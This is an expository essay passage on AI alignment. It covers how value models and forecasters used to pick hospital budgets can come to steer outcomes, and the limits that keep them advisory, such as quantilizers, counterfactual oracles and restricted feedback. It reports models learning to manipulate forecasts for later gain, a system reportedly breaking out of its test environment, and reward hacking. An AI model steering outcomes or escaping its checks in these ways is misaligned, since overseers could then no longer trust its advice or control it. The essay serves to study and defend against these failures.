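A value model's ratings could work in the same way. Nobody can observe idealized approval, so a developer might score the model on whether staff approve of a budget after living with it for a year. A favorable forecast could encourage the staff to make the budget work. Suppose, adapting a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, that

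chance of approval = 0.70 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.50).

A forecast of 50% leaves the chance of approval at 70%, and every four points added to the forecast raise it by one point.

| Forecast | Chance of approval that results | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The forecast of 76.7% is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. The forecast of 90% overstates the chance of approval by ten points but has a lower average squared error. That error has two parts. The first is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, which is zero for the fixed point and 0.01 for the exaggerated forecast. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, *q*(1 − *q*) for a true chance of *q*, which falls from 0.179 to 0.160 under the exaggerated forecast because approval becomes more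 certain. The second part falls by more than the first part rises, so training that gives a model credit for both will teach it to steer the outcome.

Ordinary retraining fits each forecast to outcomes that have already occurred and doesn't reward it for having changed them. A developer who starts by forecasting 70% approval observes 75% and raises the forecast to match. Approval then rises to 76.25%, and the developer raises the forecast again to match. Each round removes three-quarters of the gap between forecast and approval, so both settle at about 76.7%. In this example, the influence of the advice grows with use but levels off. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions, but otherwise it may never settle.

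A model can settle and still give bad advice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable forecasts converge on the one with the highest average error. An accurate model can also do harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its forecasts remain practically indistinguishable from them. A hospital that checked its value model's forecasts against later approval might find them perfectly accurate and learn nothing about whether they had improved its budgets.

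### Several answers that would all come true

Some forecasts have more than one fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI gives a probability of *p*, the true probability becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

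If the AI announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, that would become the actual chance. But an AI that aimed only to minimize its average squared error would announce that a run was certain. By this formula, a run would then follow 94.6% of the time, giving an average squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

Repeated retraining again avoids this incentive. The forecast moves to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a system could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it reaches one fixed point or another through accidents such as the starting value, not because it has a goal. The bank might still fail because of such an accident.

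Changing how the forecasts are scored helps only in part. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning it rewards honesty when forecasts can't affect outcomes. Chan (2022) found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that such rules can reward manipulation when forecasts do affect outcomes, and constructed others that discourage it in a model that includes audits. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues designed rules under which the best-scoring forecast can be made arbitrarily close to the truth. But if there are several fixed points, these rules still favor either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy.

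Another remedy is to score only answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a "counterfactual Oracle" in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An automatic system occasionally hides one of the Oracle's answers from everyone and later checks it against what happened. The Oracle is rewarded only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the reward.

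The drawback is that the answers people see are wrong whenever they affect the outcome. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the Oracle's forecast. If the company would have made 6 without a forecast, the Oracle forecasts 6 and the company makes 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read an answer is no longer in the world it describes. Heitzig argues that people consult an oracle to be influenced, so the danger lies in its freedom to choose among answers that would all come true. In one example, a startup's chance of success would be 10% if the oracle announced 10%, 80% if it announced 80%, and 90% if it announced 90%. Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead, fixed in advance by a mathematical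 rule. If the startup would have a 40% chance without any answer, then under some assumptions about how people react to ranges, the rule gives "between 10% and 40%", because repeated forecasts that began at 40% would drift down to 10%. Another version covers every self-fulfilling answer and gives 10% to 90%. Both rules remove the oracle's choice, but if two budgets both get a range of 10% to 90%, the ranges give a board little help in choosing between them.

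### When training rewards steering

These examples show when an incentive to steer exists, but a model may never learn to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a simple task. A model forecasts two quantities that both average zero, so the most accurate forecast is zero for each. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to forecast in the next round. Ordinary training, which responds only to the current error, almost never taught the model to exploit this.

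Krueger and colleagues then trained several copies in parallel and, at intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to give a wrong forecast now to make a later task easier, even though the measure of accuracy stayed the same. Frequent replacement made this more likely. In a related test without this outer selection, a simple learning method set up to pursue only immediate reward still sacrificed it for later gains in three of five runs, so leaving out the selection does not reliably prevent the behavior.

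Moving the copies among separate environments, so that a copy's influence mostly benefited its competitors, largely removed the problem in the simple tests. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where selection among copies made the system accurate sooner and also changed its users' interests more.

A supplier of value models might run a similar contest as quality control, comparing several versions and keeping those whose forecasts best match staff approval a year later. In the earlier example, the honest version has an average error of 0.179 and the exaggerating version has 0.170. The supplier would keep the exaggerating version, even if no version had learned to exaggerate because doing so improved its score.

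Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to rule out this kind of selection by training their predictor on a fixed set of records. Nothing that happened after the release of an answer could affect that training run or the choice among versions. They acknowledge that choosing versions by their errors after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research program, had warned that a system that maximized its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Under the 2026 proposal, the effects of released answers may enter the data for a later run, but only as facts to be explained. In the approval example, that is ordinary retraining, which levels off at 76.7%.

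Bengio and colleagues' safety argument concerns harms that would take many coordinated wrong answers. They bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by multiplying two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and the factor by which training might increase that share. As an illustration, if the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both quantities are small but don't measure either.

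The argument also doesn't cover unintentional errors or what people do with the model's answers. A predictor with no stake in the outcome could still overrate long contingency plans, and a planning system searching a million budgets could find the ones the predictor overrates. This kind of training addresses steering by the model, but it doesn't prevent someone else's search from exploiting the model's errors.

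### From tool to agent

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes tools from agents. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but a tool only displays the result, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent carries the action out.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that, for almost any goal, the best plan a planning tool could recommend might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The best plan would make good use of every available resource, and the tool itself is one of the most powerful. This step needn't be explicit in the plan, which could simply lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

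A value model only rates plans, so someone else would have to propose always following its ratings. But the ratings could easily favor that plan. Suppose a board usually chooses among four draft budgets rated 80, 82, 84 and 86. It would adopt a budget rated 83 on average if it ignored the ratings and 86 if it always followed them, so at face value full deference looks three points better than independent judgment. If half of the top draft's lead over the average is error, deference is still 1.5 points better. The model would rate deference lower only if it corrected for larger errors at the top of its scale, where it probably had the fewest training examples.

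One reader of Armstrong's essay objected that people can tell a tool to do a specific thing and stop. The reply was that a tool that suggests a single plan and stops may still suggest becoming an agent. Another reader pointed out that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. A defender of the argument conceded that it is certain to work only in a toy example, and that how far it generalizes is an open question.

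A plan to turn a tool into an agent also has no effect until someone accepts it. If a board votes openly to let the value model decide, the board has chosen to end the model's advisory use, which didn't turn into optimization on its own. A commenter on the essay raised a more troubling question, which was how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. For example, a hospital might first let the top-rated budget take effect unless the board objects within a month, and later shorten the month to a week, without the board ever voting on whether the ratings should decide.

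The way advice is presented can also steer outcomes, as an agent would. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?*, a discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, one participant imagines a medical system that eliminates a disease by giving the patient a report that frightens them to death. The reply is that a tool keeps finding an answer separate from presenting it, so it would not choose its words for their effect. A bare rating leaves little room for such effects, but a written justification from a value model leaves much more.

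The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will replace tools, partly because competition favors them and partly because a system that can choose its own data, computations and experiments will often become better even at answering questions. For example, suppose budgets fail whenever nursing gets less than some unknown share of the money. Finding that threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range takes on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, but only ten well-chosen ones, because each can halve the remaining range.

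Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can behave like a tool by taking no outside action. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that it operates for long enough to make up for any losses from its experiments. Hospital budgets, which produce one result a year, may not meet these conditions.

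Even if Gwern is right about performance, most of the actions he describes make answers more accurate, and none requires a system to search for highly rated plans. A value model that chose which budgets to ask people about would correct its least certain judgments, and the hospital might then be able to select harder before reaching a turning point. Another reply to Gwern is that large models gain most of their ability by learning to predict fixed data, so a system built around such a model can act even if the model didn't learn by acting.

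*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the broader claim that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This evidence concerns systems that had a task to complete. A model trained only to predict people's judgments has no such task, but a developer might well build a value model from a general system already trained to complete tasks effectively.

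### Values that steer a search

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that values must withstand unlimited search. In his account, a person's values influence which plans the person looks for, and no part of the person searches for the plan that would score highest on those values. He gives the example of a child who cares only about his mother's verdict on his work. That child gains from any plan that fools her, so she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. A child who cares about the work itself gains nothing by fooling her and has a reason to avoid fooling himself.

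A board that wants its patients to do well is like the child who cares about the work. It has no reason to look for a budget that the value model overrates, and it would want to reject one if it recognized the error. The model's ratings can then be useful even if they are badly wrong about some possible budgets, as long as few of those budgets reach the board. Turner accepts that noise will sometimes lead people to choose a worse plan, but he expects such mistakes to be small when nothing is searching for them.

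This supports the claim that advisory and optimized use differ, but it doesn't make a value model safe to optimize. A planning system that searches for the highest rating is in the position of the child who cares about the verdict, and Turner considers that arrangement dangerous. A bonus tied to the average rating can put even a finance director who cares about patients in the same position.

Selection can also favor errors when nobody is looking for them. The finance staff who kept last year's winner alongside three new drafts weren't trying to fool the model, but they still passed the turning point in the fifth year. Good intentions help only if people can recognize the errors, and Beck's workers missed most of the subtle ones.

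In a related argument about training, Turner says that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not produce a system that seeks reward. He has since acknowledged that a language model may already reason about reward before this training begins, and that the training could strengthen that reasoning. But a policy can exploit a rater's flaws without seeking high ratings, because rewarding the answers the rater accepts can make flawed answers more common. Turner's argument is therefore more reassuring about a board's deliberate choices than about habits and training processes that nobody has examined.

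### What stops the pressure from growing

The most direct way to keep optimization pressure from growing is to limit use of the value model. If a hospital board gets four ratings a year and keeps nothing from earlier rounds, it is only ever picking the best of four options, however wrong the model is. But the limit has to apply to everyone who sees the ratings, including suppliers and consultants who can pool ratings from many hospitals.

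A fixed model can't learn to steer, because nothing after its training can change it. But its errors stay fixed too, so staff and suppliers have years to learn what it overrates. A developer can replace it with a version trained on new human judgments, but choosing that version by how well its forecasts came true in hospitals that used it can favor steering, as in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues.

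When drafts come from independent sources, the ratings don't shape the board's options. MacDermott's argument for screening also requires this. The drafts can become less independent if every hospital buys the same drafting software or studies the same winning budgets, but they need not lose all independence. A finance office that calculates each ward's costs from its own payroll and patient numbers will keep writing drafts that the ratings barely influence, even if it has read last year's winning budgets.

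## What limits keep a value model advisory, and what do they cost?

A hospital board that compares only four drafts limits the damage a bad value model can do, but it also gains little from a good one. Software could write thousands of drafts at almost no cost, and some might be much better than the best of the four. The board can choose from a larger pool more safely if it doesn't always take the top-rated draft.

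### Picking at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, sorts them by expected value, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, the hospital would adopt a random draft from the top-rated tenth.

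Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that an ordinary, unselected draft is budget *a*, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm in that budget that the ratings miss, which is never below zero. The quantilizer spreads all of its probability over a fraction *q* of the drafts, so it picks any budget with probability at most *P*(*a*)/*q*. Therefore

expected harm ≤ Σ [*P*(*a*)/*q*] × *h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm of an unselected draft.

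With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary draft. If one draft in 10,000 has no billing office, the hospital adopts such a budget at most once in 1,000 decisions, however many drafts the software writes. Picking the best of a million drafts would make adopting such a budget almost certain.

Best-of-10 has the same limit, since it makes no budget more than ten times as likely. But its winner averages the 91st percentile, while a random pick from the top tenth averages the 95th. Taylor showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. The hospital can quantilize without special software by setting a screening threshold that a tenth of ordinary drafts pass and adopting the first draft that passes.

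Choosing *q* is difficult. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide what risk is acceptable. Suppose that, apart from the hidden harm, the ratings are accurate and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. The table shows the adopted budget's guaranteed average gain over the average rating, in points, after subtracting the largest possible hidden harm.

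| Fraction *q* | Gain in rating | Guaranteed gain if ordinary drafts hide 0.1 points of harm on average | Guaranteed gain if they hide 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 5.3 | −4.7 | 4.3 |

The top hundredth is the best of these choices in one case but could be disastrous in the other. To tell which case it is in, the hospital would need a fairly accurate estimate of the average hidden harm, and it can't get one from a few hundred drafts if most of the harm comes from one draft in 10,000.

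MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose 1% of ordinary budgets skip essential maintenance, and the hospital's roof collapses only after three such budgets in a row. With unselected drafts, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise the chance of skipping maintenance each year to 10%, which makes three in a row 1,000 times as likely, at one in 1,000.

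The bound also depends on the base distribution. If a supplier has trained its software on the ratings until a tenth of all drafts lack a billing office, a 0.1-quantilizer may adopt only those drafts. Quantilizing limits how strongly a single decision can select for high ratings, even when the board defers completely, but it doesn't protect against suppliers training on the ratings or staff revising drafts to raise them.

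Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the scores exploited them and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation of human demonstrations in two tasks. In the hopping task, only the quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than imitation. Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if the ratings can miss large benefits as well as harms, because a quantilizer may then discard the best options.

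### Locating the turning point

A hospital that knew where the turning point was could select right up to it. HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates this from a sample of outputs with both a rating and a score for true quality. It converts the ratings to percentiles *u*, takes the true quality *t*(*u*) at each percentile, and solves

∫₀¹ *t*(*u*) (1 + *n* ln *u*) *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0.

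The left side is the rate at which average quality changes as the number of candidates *n* grows. Increasing *n* slightly makes the selected draft more likely to come from above percentile e^(−1/*n*) and less likely to come from below it. With ten candidates, this is about the 90th percentile, so *n* should stop at ten if drafts above that percentile are no longer better, on a weighted average, than drafts below it.

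HedgeTune can also tune a softer kind of selection, in which higher-rated candidates are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses, after altering the ratings so that they ran opposite to true quality among the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned method gave about 10% higher true quality than taking the top-rated response. When a rater was wrong throughout, the method gave its ratings no weight. Aminian et al., in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, also find that softer selection helps most when the rater is poor.

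HedgeTune needs true-quality scores, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting once, from a stronger and more expensive judge. For idealized approval, the nearest equivalent to that judge might be a panel that studies each budget for a week. If the panel reviewed 200 budgets, only ten would be above the 95th percentile, and the sample would almost certainly not include the one-in-10,000 flaw, so HedgeTune could recommend far too many candidates. The hospital would also need a new sample whenever its drafting software changed.

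### Marking down unfamiliar drafts

Yu and colleagues do without true-quality scores by penalizing unusual answers. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict how the reward model represents each answer internally. The network predicts less accurately for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's rating and pick the answer with the highest result.

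The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 answers. The network had seen only answers to school mathematics problems.

| Task | Rating alone | Rating minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every set, but on the two harder ones the best policy was to ignore the ratings and pick the most ordinary answer. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format from first place to near the bottom. Making the network more accurate didn't help, because it then predicted unusual answers too well to flag them.

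A penalty like this would probably catch a budget that leaves out a billing office. It wouldn't catch a padded contingency plan if ordinary drafts often include one, and it would lower the score of a sound plan that no hospital had tried before. The penalty also becomes less effective if the hospital keeps retraining the network on its software's latest drafts, because a flaw the software has learned from the ratings would then look familiar.

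### Telling the staff less

Finance staff who revise a draft after each rating can optimize heavily for the value model's ratings in only a few drafts, whatever rule the board uses to choose. The hospital can limit this by giving the staff less information.

One option is to tell staff only whether a draft passed, so that they have no reason to keep polishing it once it has. But they can learn almost as much from a draft that barely passes as from a score. If removing one paragraph makes it fail, they know that paragraph helped it pass.

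How much a pass mark protects also depends on where it is set. The coin-toss attack on Kaggle's leaderboard used only whether each random list got at least half of the scored labels right, so a pass mark of 50% would not have slowed it. Almost no random list would have reached 55%, which is more than six standard deviations above the average, so the attacker would have learned almost nothing with a pass mark there.

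A limit on queries works more predictably. In the earlier example, an office needed 11 ratings to find ten features that the value model overrates by a point each. With four ratings, it can test only three features individually, so it gains three points instead of ten. But the limit does little if many hospitals show their ratings to the same consultant.

The Ladder reports only clear improvements, which protects well when there is a single score. Allouah and Duchi extend this to several criteria with a "Frontier Ladder", which keeps a new entry only if it clearly improves the best score under some weighting of the criteria. It also adds random noise. This works with a few criteria, but many criteria still require much more data. A board could avoid this by fixing one weighting of cost, safety and staffing before it has any drafts rated. The number of criteria then makes no difference, but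 the board can no longer ask which budget would be best if safety counted double.

All of these limits also withhold useful advice. A finance officer who has forgotten to fund a ward learns only that the draft failed, or that it didn't set a record. In Kim's table experiments, a margin strict enough to prevent harm on the financial tables also blocked every revision. A limit on feedback to staff has no effect on a supplier that trains on the ratings, or on a board that always follows them.

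### Keeping the ratings out of training data

Limiting what people see doesn't control where the records go. Even if a hospital forbade its supplier to train on the ratings and deleted them from every file it shared, the list of adopted budgets would still reflect the value model's preferences.

Full separation would mean training only on decisions that the ratings didn't influence. If the board decides one budget in five without seeing any ratings, the supplier can train only on those decisions and loses four-fifths of the data.

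The hospital would also struggle to check whether the supplier had complied. An auditor might find a column of ratings in a training file but could easily miss the ratings' influence on a list of adopted budgets. Rising ratings for new drafts would not prove a breach, since the software may simply have improved.

A hospital could plant a harmless quirk in the ratings, such as an extra half-point for listing wards in alphabetical order. If the share of alphabetical drafts later rose from 50% to 60%, in samples of 400 drafts each, the rise would be about 2.8 standard errors, good evidence that the ratings had somehow reached the software. Not finding the quirk would prove much less, because training might have picked up other features first. The test also makes the advice slightly worse, and it would mislead the hospital if staff noticed the quirk and began using it themselves.

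Separation is still necessary when a supplier promises to train cautiously. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when a reasoning model later trains online.

Even perfect separation only prevents optimization through training. Staff could still revise drafts until the ratings rose, and hospitals could still copy one another's top-rated budgets.

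### Deciding before seeing the rating

A board that defers too readily to the model's ratings could choose a budget before looking at them. Researchers call this kind of measure *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think before they get the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier work in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance on AI.

Bad advice from an AI can still influence people who decide before seeing it. The participants in Kahn's aircraft experiment and Rosbach's pathologists all gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and wrong advice still swayed some of them. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much deference deciding first prevents.

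Liu and Gao's own experiments tested language models in place of the human user. The models checked computer code for security flaws using notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to investigate alarms and accept reassurance. If boards behave the same way, they will question a low rating and approve a high one, even though selection concentrates the value model's errors in the highly rated drafts.

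Telling the models to be more sceptical didn't reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points in one set of tests but failed on new data. Checking each note against the code in a separate step worked better, raising one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. For a hospital, this suggests having someone check the main reasons for a high rating against the hospital's own accounts, instead of just reminding the board that the value model can be wrong.

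Having the board choose before seeing the model's ratings also lets the hospital measure how often the board defers to the model. Suppose the board's first choice differs from the model's top-rated draft in 60 of 100 decisions, and the board switches to the top-rated draft in 18 of those 60. It has deferred in 30% of the cases where deference could have changed the result.

The drawback is that the board has to study every draft itself, which is much of the work it hoped to avoid. Its members may also stick to a poor first choice. Kahn's participants often failed to follow correct advice, although we can't tell from the experiment whether committing to an answer first was the reason. The board's first choice also comes too late to matter if the planning software has already used the ratings to pick three finalists from a million drafts.

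### Is a weaker advisor still worth having?

One objection to all these limits is that they make the value model less useful. They burden a hospital in every decision, including the many in which the model would have been right.

But the early steps of selection bring much of the benefit. If the ratings were perfect and followed a bell curve, a random pick from the top tenth would be 1.8 standard deviations better than an average draft, and the best of a million would be 4.9 better. Picking from the top tenth would therefore give the hospital over a third of the gain it would get from the best of a million, while making no budget more than ten times as likely.

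Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the cost of a limit directly. They simulated robots that start from a policy copied from recorded behavior, consider 256 variations of its plan at each step, and favor those that a learned scorer rates highly. Bakshi and Bose prove that the true gain from any such selection falls short of the apparent gain by at most

σ × *s*,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the candidates and *s* measures how unevenly the selection weights them. For a random pick from the top tenth, *s* is 3. For the single best of 256, it is about 16.

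Their rule picks the weighting with the best guaranteed gain. To estimate σ, they rank 100 pairs of the robot's own candidate plans by true quality and count how often the scorer orders a pair the same way. If the scorer matches the true order no more often than chance, the rule turns the search off. The table compares average true performance under this rule, under hard search, and under the copied policy run without the scorer.

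| Task | Without the scorer | Hard search | Limited search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 412 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopping | 502 | 356 | 539 |
| Opening a drawer, simulated labels | 898 | 504 | 840 |
| Opening a drawer, human labels | 898 | 216 | 852 |
| Sliding a plate | 1,111 | 436 | 959 |

Limited search beat hard search in all five tasks, but it did worse than ignoring the scorer in every task except hopping. Most of these averages come from 10 to 50 runs, and the differences in the running and hopping tasks are uncertain. On another task, opening a window, hard search raised performance from 295 to between 375 and 392, and the cautious rule produced a smaller gain.

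Caution also reduced performance in other experiments. In *UBP2* (2026), also on robot planning, penalizing uncertain plans substantially lowered performance on most tasks. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found that a cautious method of selecting language-model answers avoided reward hacking but stopped improving early, so it missed gains where the rater was reliable. The paper's alternative method adjusts its caution to the pattern of ratings for each question, and it reached higher true quality. But its estimate of that pattern can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidate answers, so it would not help a board with four drafts.

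Because of these losses, a hospital should base its limits on how well the value model rates the drafts it will actually choose among. Ordinary accuracy tests may not show this. One of Bakshi and Bose's scorers judged 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its ratings of the robot's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the plans' true quality.

The check also needs an independent judge. When the person whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 test pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the robot barely searched and opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

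Better labels helped more than any limit on search. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 simulated labels on plans the robot had produced while searching. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer task instead of 504. When they also penalized plans on which five scorers disagreed, hard search scored 975, better than the copied policy's 898. A hospital could similarly have people review the drafts its software rates highest, and relax its limits only as the value model gets better at scoring those drafts.
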